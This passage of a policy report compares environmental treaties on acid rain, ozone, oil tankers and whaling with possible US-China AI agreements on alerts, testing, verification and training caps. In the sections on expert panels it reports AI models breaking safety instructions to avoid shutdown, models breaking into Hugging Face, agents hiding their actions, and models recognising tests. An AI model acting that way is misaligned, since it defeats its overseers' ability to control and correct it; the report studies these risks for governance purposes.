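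Regimes can also produce knowledge, for example by running monitoring programmes. Breitmeier and colleagues used regression to test whether regimes that contributed more to knowledge were more effective. Each figure in the table is the number by which the odds of a good result are multiplied when a regime's contribution rises one step on the scale.

| Database | Good result | Odds multiplied by | Cases | Statistically significant |
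|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle | Change in behaviour | 7.8 | 27 | At the 5 per cent level |
| Oslo-Seattle | Progress towards the collective optimum | 12.4 | 26 | Only at the 10 per cent level |
| International Regimes Database | Compliance | 1.7 | 55 | No |
| International Regimes Database | Improvement in the problem | 1.0 | 72 | No |

The large effects come from the small samples. The 95 per cent interval for the first figure runs from about 1.5 to 39, so the data are consistent with a benefit anywhere from modest to very large. The larger database gives no good evidence of a benefit.

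Causation may also run in the other direction. Governments that already want to reduce pollution are more willing to pay for research on it, and a successful regime can attract money and scientists. Hindsight may also bias the knowledge scores, as it may the malignancy scores. Breitmeier and colleagues acknowledge that neither database is detailed enough to show how regimes develop over time, so individual histories are better evidence of whether knowledge or cooperation came first.

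### Europe measured its pollution before agreeing to cut it

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén argued in a newspaper that sulphur from across Europe was making Sweden's rain and lakes more acidic. When Sweden took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), other members replied that sulphur was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the Swedish delegate changed the other members' minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

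Eleven countries then measured the problem together in an OECD project. They drew up "blame matrices", tables that estimate how much of each country's sulphur lands in every other country. Helm and Sprinz later needed the same kind of figures to calculate the collective optimum. The project concluded in 1977 that emissions from abroad measurably affected the air in every European country. A permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, started that year and became part of the 1979 convention. The convention's first protocol, in 1984, covered only EMEP's funding, and the first to require cuts followed in 1985.

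The monitoring programme came before the successful cuts, so the cuts could not have created it, although a growing wish for cleaner air could have produced both. Paying for measurements committed governments to very little, but once they had accepted a common set of figures, none could easily deny that its smoke crossed borders.

A partly mistaken belief also led one government to act. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was seriously threatening Europe's forests, newspapers published many photographs of dying trees, and West Germany acted almost immediately. Grennfelt and colleagues say the alarms were often exaggerated, and note that it was difficult to establish that acid deposition was the only cause of the damage. Shared measurements had little effect on several Eastern European states, which signed the 1985 protocol but made little progress until their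 industries collapsed around 1990.

Scientists had more influence on the details of later agreements. In 1988 the parties decided to base new negotiations on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that ecosystems can absorb without significant damage. Each country mapped its own, and researchers used a computer model to find the cheapest way of protecting ecosystems to a chosen degree. The 1994 Oslo Protocol used these results to set national ceilings in place of a uniform percentage cut. Aakvik and Tjøtta nevertheless found no significant effect from either the Oslo Protocol or its much less scientific predecessor.

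### Ozone and climate

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, two years after British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica but before researchers had established its cause. In 1988 an international scientific review attributed the hole mainly to CFCs and similar chemicals. In 1990 the parties to the treaty agreed to phase out CFCs completely instead of halving their use.

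The protocol made this kind of revision routine by requiring the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, using the findings of expert panels. One panel studies the ozone layer and another the effects of ultraviolet radiation. A panel on technology and economics, many of whose members come from industry, advises governments on which uses of a chemical have workable substitutes. Companies had much of the information this panel needed, and those that expected to sell substitutes had a reason to provide it.

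The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up in 1988, has produced what may be the most thorough scientific assessments of any international problem. Governments approve the summaries line by line. In 1995 the panel found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 it called human-caused warming unequivocal. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

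Emissions might have risen even faster without the IPCC, so their rise does not prove that it had no effect. But governments went much further on ozone in 1987 than on climate at Kyoto ten years later, even though the evidence on ozone was weaker. The main reason must lie outside the science, most likely in the costs and conflicts of interest described in the previous section. Climate scientists raised *p* close to 1, but each country still gets little of the benefit from its own cuts.

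Knowledge could make more of a difference for AI. In the earlier example of a cap on training, a state would hold back without a treaty if its own restraint were worth more than 8 units to it. Suppose that the state would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and that holding back would prevent the catastrophe. It should then hold back if it puts the probability of catastrophe from its next training run above 8 per cent. Evidence that raised its estimate from 2 per cent to 10 would remove the conflict of interest, while evidence that lowered it to 0.1 per cent would make a cap even harder to agree.

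### Two assessment bodies for AI

AI now has two international assessments modelled loosely on this kind of work. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on about 100 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It summarises research on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. Its second full edition came out in February 2026.

The UN General Assembly created the other body in August 2025. Its 40 members, including two each from the United States and China, serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. Its first assessment (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) appeared in July. At the launch, António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments have known about climate change for three decades.

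The panel's latest output is a September brief on the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), notes that the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings. That independence probably helped the panel publish within about two months, while an IPCC assessment takes years. But governments can dismiss the findings more easily because they have not endorsed them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the same tension between governments, which want assessments that fit political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence.

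The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*. Critics also question the panel's neutrality. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed AI companies it has assessed. Such criticism matters even if the panel's science is sound, because shared measurements helped in Europe only after governments accepted them.

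The General Assembly restricted the panel's mandate to civilian matters, so the panel cannot assess military uses of AI, which are the ones that most worry rival states considering a limit on AI training.

### What experts agree on, and what they do not

The UN panel's members broadly agree that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. They also agree that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that models in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The statement that accompanied the July assessment quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This leaves open how likely such harm is.

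The panel is just as cautious about particular dangers. The September brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a reason to think AI will stay controllable. The July assessment finds that AI is lowering the expertise that terrorists and other private groups need for biological and chemical attacks, but that the size of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, remain poorly understood.

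Experts can also interpret the same incident differently. The panel's default reading of the Hugging Face breach is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. If poor security were the only problem, better containment might be enough. But if training is the cause, more capable models may get around the same safeguards, and the case for limiting training is stronger.

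Estimates of the overall danger vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10 per cent or more. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and its questions were about AI in general, not one training run. But the range of answers shows how far apart governments could be if they listened to different experts.

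The disagreement continued in 2026 among people who follow the technology closely. Lifland and Amodei, for example, both take the danger seriously but differ over whether a long slowdown is needed. Settling their dispute would therefore require evidence about how quickly safety methods can improve, rather than more evidence that AI can be dangerous.

### Can knowledge of AI settle?

Sulphur dioxide behaved the same way in 1985 as in 1977, so the early measurements stayed useful while governments negotiated. Measurements of AI go out of date much faster. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow three- to eightfold between annual assessments, and at least a hundredfold over a four-year cycle like that of the ozone panels.

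A score on a dangerous-capability test describes one model and loses its value when the next one comes out, but the finding that models can recognise when they are being tested probably applies to later models too, until developers find a remedy. Governments could base a testing agreement on longer-lasting findings like this, for instance by requiring tests that are harder to recognise, and leave experts to update the individual tests.

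Access to data may be a greater obstacle than speed. European governments could measure sulphur from abroad at stations on their own territory, whether or not the polluter cooperated. An AI model's dangerous abilities may be undetectable outside the company that developed it until somebody uses them. The UN panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. AI companies also have less reason to be open than the makers of CFC substitutes had, because a finding that their models are dangerous could delay their products without creating a market for new ones.

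Waiting for better evidence is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may mean adopting the wrong measures, but waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. Scientists learned about acid rain partly from lakes that had already lost their fish. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity never recovers. Researchers must instead rely on tests and smaller accidents, which may not resemble the worst case.

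Governments already know enough for an alert agreement, because they can want warnings of serious incidents without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The alerts would also give them a shared record to study. A testing agreement would need companies to provide more access, which governments could require by law. A training limit depends most on how likely a catastrophe is, which experts disagree about. Governments might still agree to one as a precaution, as they did with the first ozone controls in 1987, but those controls were cheap.

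The European example suggests that, before agreeing on any limit, the United States and China could jointly pay for research on how to test AI models, as European governments paid for EMEP in 1984. Scientists from both countries could compare methods on models that are already public, while each country kept its companies' most sensitive data at home. This would not reveal what the newest systems can do, but both governments would have helped design the tests before a result went against either of them.

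## Verification

Verification means collecting and checking evidence that the parties to an agreement are keeping their commitments. Even if American and Chinese scientists designed safety tests together, each government would need to know whether the other was running them. States need verification most when breaking the agreement would bring a large advantage. A government that gives up a strategic lead will want good evidence that its rival has done the same, while one that only promises to pass on warnings can accept more uncertainty.

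### Four sources of evidence

Suppose the four states on the lake have agreed to treat their sewage. Under self-reporting, each government would report how much it treats. This is cheap, but a government that breaks the rules can also file a false report. Under independent monitoring, the states would set up a commission that none of them controls to run meters at the sewage works. Under inspection, officials from the other states could visit the works and look at the pumps and records.

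All of these need the cooperation of the state under scrutiny, but detection from outside its territory does not. A state can sample the water along its own shore without its neighbour being able to prevent it, and use the currents to work out where the sewage came from. It may not learn which sewage works is at fault.

### Tanker discharges and tanker equipment

MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, allows a rare comparison between two ways of regulating the same industry. It limited how much oil crews could discharge and required tankers to carry equipment that left them with less oil to get rid of. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes both sets of rules.

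After delivering its cargo, an average tanker still had about 400 tons of oil, or 0.4 per cent of the load, clinging to its tanks. Crews used to wash this residue out at sea. Under MARPOL's tightest limit, a tanker could discharge at most one 15,000th of its cargo capacity on each voyage without cargo. A ship that carries 100,000 tons could therefore discharge about 6.7 tons, so its crew had to keep more than 98 per cent of the residue on board.

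The equipment rules covered segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater, and crude oil washing, in which the crew cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of water. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

| Rule | How a violation comes to light | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| No visible oil within 50 miles of the coast | Aircraft or patrol ships see a slick | Courts of the state that detects it |
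| No more than 60 litres per mile further out | Aircraft or patrol ships see a slick | Courts of the state where the ship is registered |
| No more than one 15,000th of capacity per voyage | The tanker arrives to load oil with clean tanks | Courts of the state that detects it, or of the state where the ship is registered |
| Required equipment on board | Inspectors look at the ship during construction or in any port | Courts of the state that detects it, which can also detain the ship |

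By the early 1990s, shipowners complied with the equipment rules on well over 90 per cent of the tankers covered, while crews still commonly violated the discharge limits.

Based on costs alone, one would have expected the opposite. Segregated tanks added $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, with no benefit to the owner. Careful handling of the residue could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage, but the saving went to the oil's owner, and independent tanker owners carried other people's oil. Oil companies supported the discharge limit partly because it would force the independents to stop dumping the companies' oil.

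Both sets of rules applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipping companies a financial reason to cheat. Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) therefore attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

A discharge takes place far from land and leaves little evidence of which ship was responsible. Inspectors at loading ports could have caught ships that exceeded the total limit, but the governments there were selling the oil and had little reason to hold up the tankers that came to collect it. Missing equipment, by contrast, is visible for as long as the ship sails. If an inspector has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it at each port call, the chance that somebody notices it within 20 calls is

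1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

Most violations were prevented early, because an owner who wanted a tanker without segregated tanks had to find a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. These firms were few and gained nothing from helping an owner break the rules. Governments could also add the equipment check to existing port inspections. Detention, an enforcement measure, cost a ship's owner far more than most fines did.

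High compliance does not prove that the equipment rules changed what owners did, because crude oil washing recovers oil that can be sold and some owners would have adopted it anyway. The installation of segregated tanks is better evidence, since owners gained nothing from it. Mitchell's case also shows that easily verified rules can be hard to negotiate. Most shipping states objected to the equipment rules and accepted them largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

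### The return of CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol requires its parties to report their production of ozone-depleting chemicals. According to those reports, the world had stopped making CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, by the start of 2010. Three years later, scientists noticed that its concentration in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than before, when it should have been falling faster.

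They could calculate emissions from that concentration because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Let *M* be the amount in the atmosphere and *τ* its average lifetime in years. Each year *M*/*τ* disappears, so

emissions = change in *M* + *M*/*τ*

Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of the gas and that its lifetime is 50 years. About 100,000 tonnes then disappear each year. If the total falls by only 30,000 tonnes in a year, new emissions must have replaced the other 70,000.

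Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks CFC-11, so emissions should have declined gradually but not stopped. The estimates in the table, in thousands of tonnes a year, come from NOAA (2021), the US agency whose monitoring network first showed the problem. A second, independent network found the same changes.

| Period | Global emissions | Emissions from eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
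| 2014–2017 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global ranges overlap, but scientists know the changes better than the levels because an error in the assumed lifetime would shift every year's estimate in the same direction. They estimate the rise at 13 ± 7 thousand tonnes and the later fall at 17 ± 7 thousand tonnes.

The global measurements came from remote sites and could not show who was responsible. Scientists found the main source using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Plumes of polluted air reaching the islands had contained more CFC-11 since 2013. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced 'mystery emissions' of CFCs back to eastern China*, written by members of the research team, explains that they used weather data to trace the plumes, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60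 per cent of the global increase. Journalists and an environmental group also found evidence on the ground that factories were still making and using the gas.

After NOAA scientists announced the global rise in 2018, the treaty's parties called for action and China promised stricter enforcement and inspections. Emissions from eastern China in 2019 were two-thirds below their 2014–2017 average. (NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* calls this a 33 per cent decline, but 33 per cent is the share that remained.) The timing suggests that exposure helped, but measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already falling during 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the announcement.

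Locating the main factories also took some luck, because the stations could not have done so if the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, or in India, Russia or most of Africa. Nobody has identified the sources of the rest of the global increase. Air measurements also miss gas that has not yet escaped. The unreported production may have left 90,000 to 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 in foam and other products, which will leak for years.

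An emission also doesn't always prove a violation. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that eastern China still released 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-depleting chemical. The treaty ended the chemical's use as a solvent by 2010 but lets factories use it as a raw material, so somebody has to visit the factories to learn which use caused the emissions.

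### Three decades of false whaling reports

The 1946 whaling convention relied on its members' own reports until 1972. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the reported Soviet catch with formerly secret industry records. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, or one in three. In the Antarctic, the fleets reported 2,710 humpbacks but killed 48,721. They reported four southern right whales but killed 3,368.

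The false reports also misled the International Whaling Commission, which set the rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales but recorded many of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were killing too many males. It lowered the minimum length so that they would take more females, which were in fact the whales that most needed protection.

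Norway proposed international observers for whaling in 1954, but the International Whaling Commission did not introduce them until 1972. The Soviet Union kept finding reasons to delay, often with Japan's help, and at one point insisted on observers from communist countries only. A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains the reluctance. According to the report, 60 per cent of the whales in the Soviet Antarctic catch were killed in violation of the rules, and the fleets would lose all of that illegal catch if outside inspectors came on board.

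Other members had good reasons for suspicion. Humpback populations off eastern Australia and New Zealand collapsed in the early 1960s, and the whaling stations there had to close. Soviet whalers also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Yet no government raised a formal objection, and the full deception came out only in 1994, after the Cold War.

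Even placing observers on ships did not end illegal Soviet whaling. By agreement, Soviet ships carried Japanese observers and Japanese ships carried Soviet ones. Some of the Japanese observers knew about illegal Soviet catches and let them continue while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan.

Observers still seem to have made cheating harder. According to *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015), Japanese fleets in the North Pacific reported that 97 per cent of the female sperm whales they caught in 1968 and 1969 were at least 11.6 metres long, then the legal minimum. The true figure for Soviet fleets in the same ocean was under 7 per cent. In 1973 and 1974, with observers on board, the Japanese figure fell to about 12 per cent. The size limit had also been lowered by then, which contributed to the fall because Japanese whalers no longer needed to claim 11.6 metres.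 But the lower limit cannot explain why their earlier figures were so far from the Soviet ones.

### What made cheating visible

A rule is easier to verify if it concerns something outsiders can measure, if the regulated activity passes through few places or firms, and if outsiders can detect a violation without the violator's consent.

Whaling met the first two conditions. Anyone on deck could count whales, and the Soviet Union processed most of its catch on a few factory ships. Verification failed because those ships carried no independent observers. CFC-11 was nearly the reverse. The parties did not know where the factories were, but they could measure the gas in air that had drifted over other countries. Tanker owners could refuse an inspection only by staying out of port, which would have left them with no business.

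These cases may make treaties look easier to verify than they are, because they include only the violations that somebody eventually discovered.

### Counting chips and data centres

Training compute is measurable in the sense these treaties required. The number of operations a data centre can perform is

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × seconds × share of capacity in use

If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity, they reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A site with fewer than about 800 such chips could not reach that total in a year at the same rate. An inspector who has counted the chips can therefore calculate the most computation the site could have used for training, without seeing its software.

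The supply chain for chips is also concentrated, so it has few control points, as tanker construction did with its small number of shipyards, and the biggest data centres are hard to overlook. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 review, examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres and groups them by what they require from the suspected state. National technical means, such as satellite images, need little or no access to its territory. A second group needs its permission, and a third depends on rules about the chips themselves.

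Detection from outside would reveal much less about AI than it did about CFC-11. A satellite can show a large building with a heavy power supply, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for users. Verifying that requires access to the building or special equipment.

An inspector who reads training code might learn how to build a better model, a risk that did not arise when inspectors checked tankers for ballast tanks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this trade-off between transparency and security as one of the main challenges. In one of the report's schemes, as summarised by the Oxford Martin School, data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification. Both sides would also check and trust a separate data centre, which could run calculations on confidential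 records without revealing them. Under a treaty with a compute cap, for example, a developer's records would go into this separate centre, and the other government would learn only whether the developer had kept to the limit.

The Oxford report also points out that negative claims are harder to prove. A state can let inspectors into a data centre to count the chips, but it can't so easily show that it has no other data centre. Atmospheric monitoring avoided this problem for CFC-11 because emissions from declared and undeclared factories mix in the air. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a complete record of chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors would know to ask about a missing chip even if nobody had found the building it was in.

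Chips already in use would be harder to include. MARPOL dealt with a similar problem by giving older ships an easier option and applying the full requirements only to new ones. An AI treaty could likewise require built-in monitoring for new chips and ordinary inspections for the rest. Frontier developers replace their chips much sooner than shipowners replaced tankers, so most chips in frontier data centres could have built-in monitoring within several years.

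### The joint US-Chinese-British paper

Verification also faces a political obstacle, because each government may distrust the other's technology. In November 2026, American, Chinese and British researchers published a joint study of the problem, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues). It argues that governments should first turn a general goal, such as safe development, into concrete claims that somebody can check. It discusses three complementary approaches. Roughly, oversight-based verification relies on people who audit a developer, proof-based verification on technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure-based verification on checks built into the chips or data centres.

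The paper describes methods of varying maturity that need further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. It also considers how China and the United States could develop the methods in a way both would trust. The Chinese and American co-authors do not speak for their governments, but their agreement on a common framework suggests that experts on both sides see verification as more than a pretext for spying.

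Amodo, a company that builds verification tools, gives examples of checkable claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. One is that the model running on certain chips is a specific model that has passed agreed tests. Another is that a training run is using agreed code and data. Amodo has a commercial interest in such work, but says it needs governments and companies to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

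### Rules about conduct

Rules on how developers behave are harder to verify than rules on chips. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), which contains the training limit described earlier, would also restrict dangerous AI research. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties would not trust each other. But a researcher can think of a better training method without any distinctive building or equipment, so violations of a research ban would be even harder to observe than violations of the limit on oil discharges far from land.

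People inside the laboratories are the most likely source of evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as one type of verification, alongside tamper-resistant software records and hardware checks. It notes that existing rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on developers to report on their own systems, and that these reports do not replace outside checks. The whaling figures support the need for outside checks. The Soviet case also suggests that whistleblowing has limits, since many whalers and biologists knew the true catch for decades, but revealing it was a crime.

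The rules that are easiest to verify may not be the ones that would do most for safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that an ideal agreement might allow a model only after international approval of its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. It uses compute thresholds instead because the science of AI safety is not yet developed enough for governments to say what an adequate safety case would contain. Compute thresholds are a weaker stand-in for safety than segregated ballast tanks were for clean seas. A ship that never puts ballast in its cargo tanks has much less oily water to discharge, but a developer that stays under a compute threshold may still have a dangerous model.

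### How better algorithms erode a compute cap

Better algorithms weaken a fixed compute cap by raising what Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, calls "software efficiency". If, for illustration, algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* operations would allow models that would have needed *C* × 3ᵗ operations when states adopted the cap. After two years, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would permit models that had originally needed 9 × 10²⁵.

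The parties could keep capability constant by cutting the cap to a third each year. After four years it would be 81 times lower. About 10 chips could then reach the cap within a year, down from about 800, so inspectors would have to track a very large number of small sites instead of a few big ones. Algorithmic progress therefore threatens two of the conditions, because it makes compute a worse measure of danger and increases the number of sites to inspect.

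Better technology helped the European air pollution treaties, because it made it easier to stay within the limits without making sulphur more harmful.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on what models can do would avoid this problem if states could agree how to measure those abilities. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

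A language model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower scores mean better predictions. An algorithm that improves a model's predictions lowers the score, however little compute the developer used, so better algorithms would not weaken a limit on perplexity the way they weaken a compute cap.

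Before comparing models, the parties would need to agree on details such as the unit used for scoring. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of 1 in 2⁴⁰. One model splits the passage into 10 pieces and gets a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. The other splits it into 20 and gets 2², or 4, although it predicts the passage no better. Scoring per character instead of per piece removes the difference.

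Anthropic's objections are more fundamental. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with others on better measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could easily game it. He also expected that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on graded tasks. Such training can make a model much better at programming or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

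Kaplan's last objection is the most serious for a treaty, because a limit that redirects effort may leave the danger unchanged. A compute cap could handle reinforcement learning better if it counted every stage of training. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether a threshold should cover only the first stage or later stages as well.

Perplexity is also harder to check from outside, because somebody has to run the model on an agreed text. That requires access to the model and confidence that it is the one the company uses. If developers reported their own measurements, other states would be in much the same position as the whaling commission when whalers reported the lengths of the whales they caught. OpenAI's idea therefore fits better into an agreement that already gives independent testers access to models than into one that depends on counting chips.

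### What states could check in each agreement

| Agreement | Possible with current methods | Would need new methods or access | Likely to remain hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert agreement | Whether the line works and somebody answers | Whether companies tell their own government about incidents | Whether a state has kept an incident secret |
| Testing agreement | Whether published models behave as reported | Whether a company uses the same model that it submitted for testing | Whether the tests would reveal every danger |
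| Training limit | Whether a declared site has roughly the stated number of chips | Whether those chips were used for large training runs | Whether a state has undeclared chips or research |

Under an alert agreement, a government could estimate what share of incidents its partner reports. Suppose that China discovers ten incidents on its own networks that began in American laboratories, and the United States had already alerted it to seven of them. China could then estimate that American alerts cover about 70 per cent of incidents. The true share would probably be lower, because a government has more reason to report an incident that the other side is likely to discover anyway. Still, the estimate would be better than what the whaling commission had, and making it requires nobody's permission. An alert agreement can also work despite gaps in reporting, since each alert is useful on its own.

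Testing is easier to check from outside than training. Once a company releases a model, foreign testers can examine its behaviour without an invitation, and if the company publishes the weights, they can run the model themselves. They could then compare their results with those the other government has shared. This would not cover models used only inside companies, which may be the most capable ones. For those, a developer could register a fingerprint of the tested model, a short number calculated from its weights that changes if anyone alters them. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in use, provided they trusted the equipment that calculated it.

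A training limit needs the most reliable verification but currently has the least reliable. A tanker without the right tanks could be caught at any port over decades of sailing, but a training run may be over in a month, so an inspector has few chances to catch it before the model exists. Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that perfect verification is impossible. He would settle for making cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice. That standard is reasonable for most treaties, including those on oil and ozone, but it is less reassuring if a single undetected training run could cause a catastrophe.

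Military systems would be the hardest to include. The Oxford report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI in sensitive fields such as weapons. A treaty could leave them out and still cover the training of large models in data centres, but each side would have to accept that it could not inspect part of the other's AI programme.

Verification equipment takes time to design, test and install, and governments could start this work before they agree on what to limit. Norway's proposal for whaling observers took 18 years to put into practice, and by then most of the humpbacks it might have protected were dead. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies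 asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

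## Participation and trade measures

Inspectors can check only the states that have joined a treaty, and no government has to join one. A state that stays out still benefits from the cleaner air or safer AI that the members' efforts produce, and it breaks no promise by doing nothing. For about three decades economists have studied how many states will join if each joins only when that leaves it better off, and they usually conclude that very few will.

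### Why only three states join

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, assumes that each state looks after itself and that a treaty's members choose together whatever is best for them as a group. Suppose that each state that acts pays 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. If *k* states act, then

- a state that acts gets 2*k* − 5
- a state that does not act gets 2*k*

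Nobody acts alone, because that would mean giving up 5 to gain 2. Two treaty members wouldn't act either, since each would end up with 4 − 5 = −1. With three members, each ends up with 6 − 5 = 1, so they act.

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves | What the others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Stop, because the remaining two would lose by acting |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | Carry on |
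| 10 | 15 | 18 | Carry on |

A group of three is stable. No member wants to leave, and an outsider that joined would get 3 instead of 6. Any larger group loses members until three remain.

This is true whether there are 10 states or 100, because the calculation does not depend on the total. But the total affects how much the treaty achieves. Three states out of 10 would bring 30 per cent of the gains from full cooperation, while three out of 100 would bring 3 per cent.

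In general, the number of states in the stable group is the smallest whole number above *c*/*b*, the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each state. In the lake example *c*/*b* is 3, so the stable group has four members, which is every state on the lake. If the lake had ten states, four would still join and six would free ride.

The rule is discouraging because it implies that fewer states cooperate when each one's action brings larger benefits. If the benefit rose from 2 to 4, the stable group would shrink to two. In another of Barrett's examples, acting costs a state 149 and benefits every state by 1. As many as 150 states can then cooperate fully, but each ends up only 1 better off. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already concluded that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

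A group of a hundred states might try to hold together by agreeing that if any member left, all the others would stop acting forever, which game theorists call a grim strategy. But once one state had left, each of the other 99 would get 193 by continuing to act and nothing by carrying out the threat. They would soon agree to drop the threat, and the state that left would have known this. Among three states the threat is believable, because the two that remain are better off stopping.

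The limit of three depends on assumptions about how governments decide whether to leave. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, shows that at most three states also join in another standard model, where each further cut costs more than the last. But larger groups can hold if governments consider whether their own exit would lead others to leave. A group of five is stable because its members know that if one left, a second would follow, leaving only three. By the same reasoning, groups of 8, 13 and 20 are stable.

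### If only three states matter

American and Chinese companies make the most powerful AI models, and few other countries have developers close behind. If only three states could build dangerous systems, the stable group would include all of them, and their treaty would achieve everything that cooperation could. With the same payoffs, two states would have no reason to sign a treaty, since each would give up 5 to gain 4. A treaty between the United States and China alone makes sense only if each country's restraint benefits each of them by more than half of what the restrained country gives up.

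Having few states to recruit also affects how ambitious a treaty should be. In Harstad's model, states that give only partial weight to one another's interests when they set targets attract more members, because joining requires less of them. With a weight of *w*, up to 1 + 2/*w* states join, so full weight gives three members and a weight of one-tenth gives 21. Each of the 21 cuts as much as each of the three, because it gives a little weight to many more partners. This is a good argument for the modest national pledges of the Paris Agreement, but it fails if there are only three states to recruit. Three states that gave each other a weight of one-tenth would each do a tenth as much, and there would be no other states to join and make up for it.

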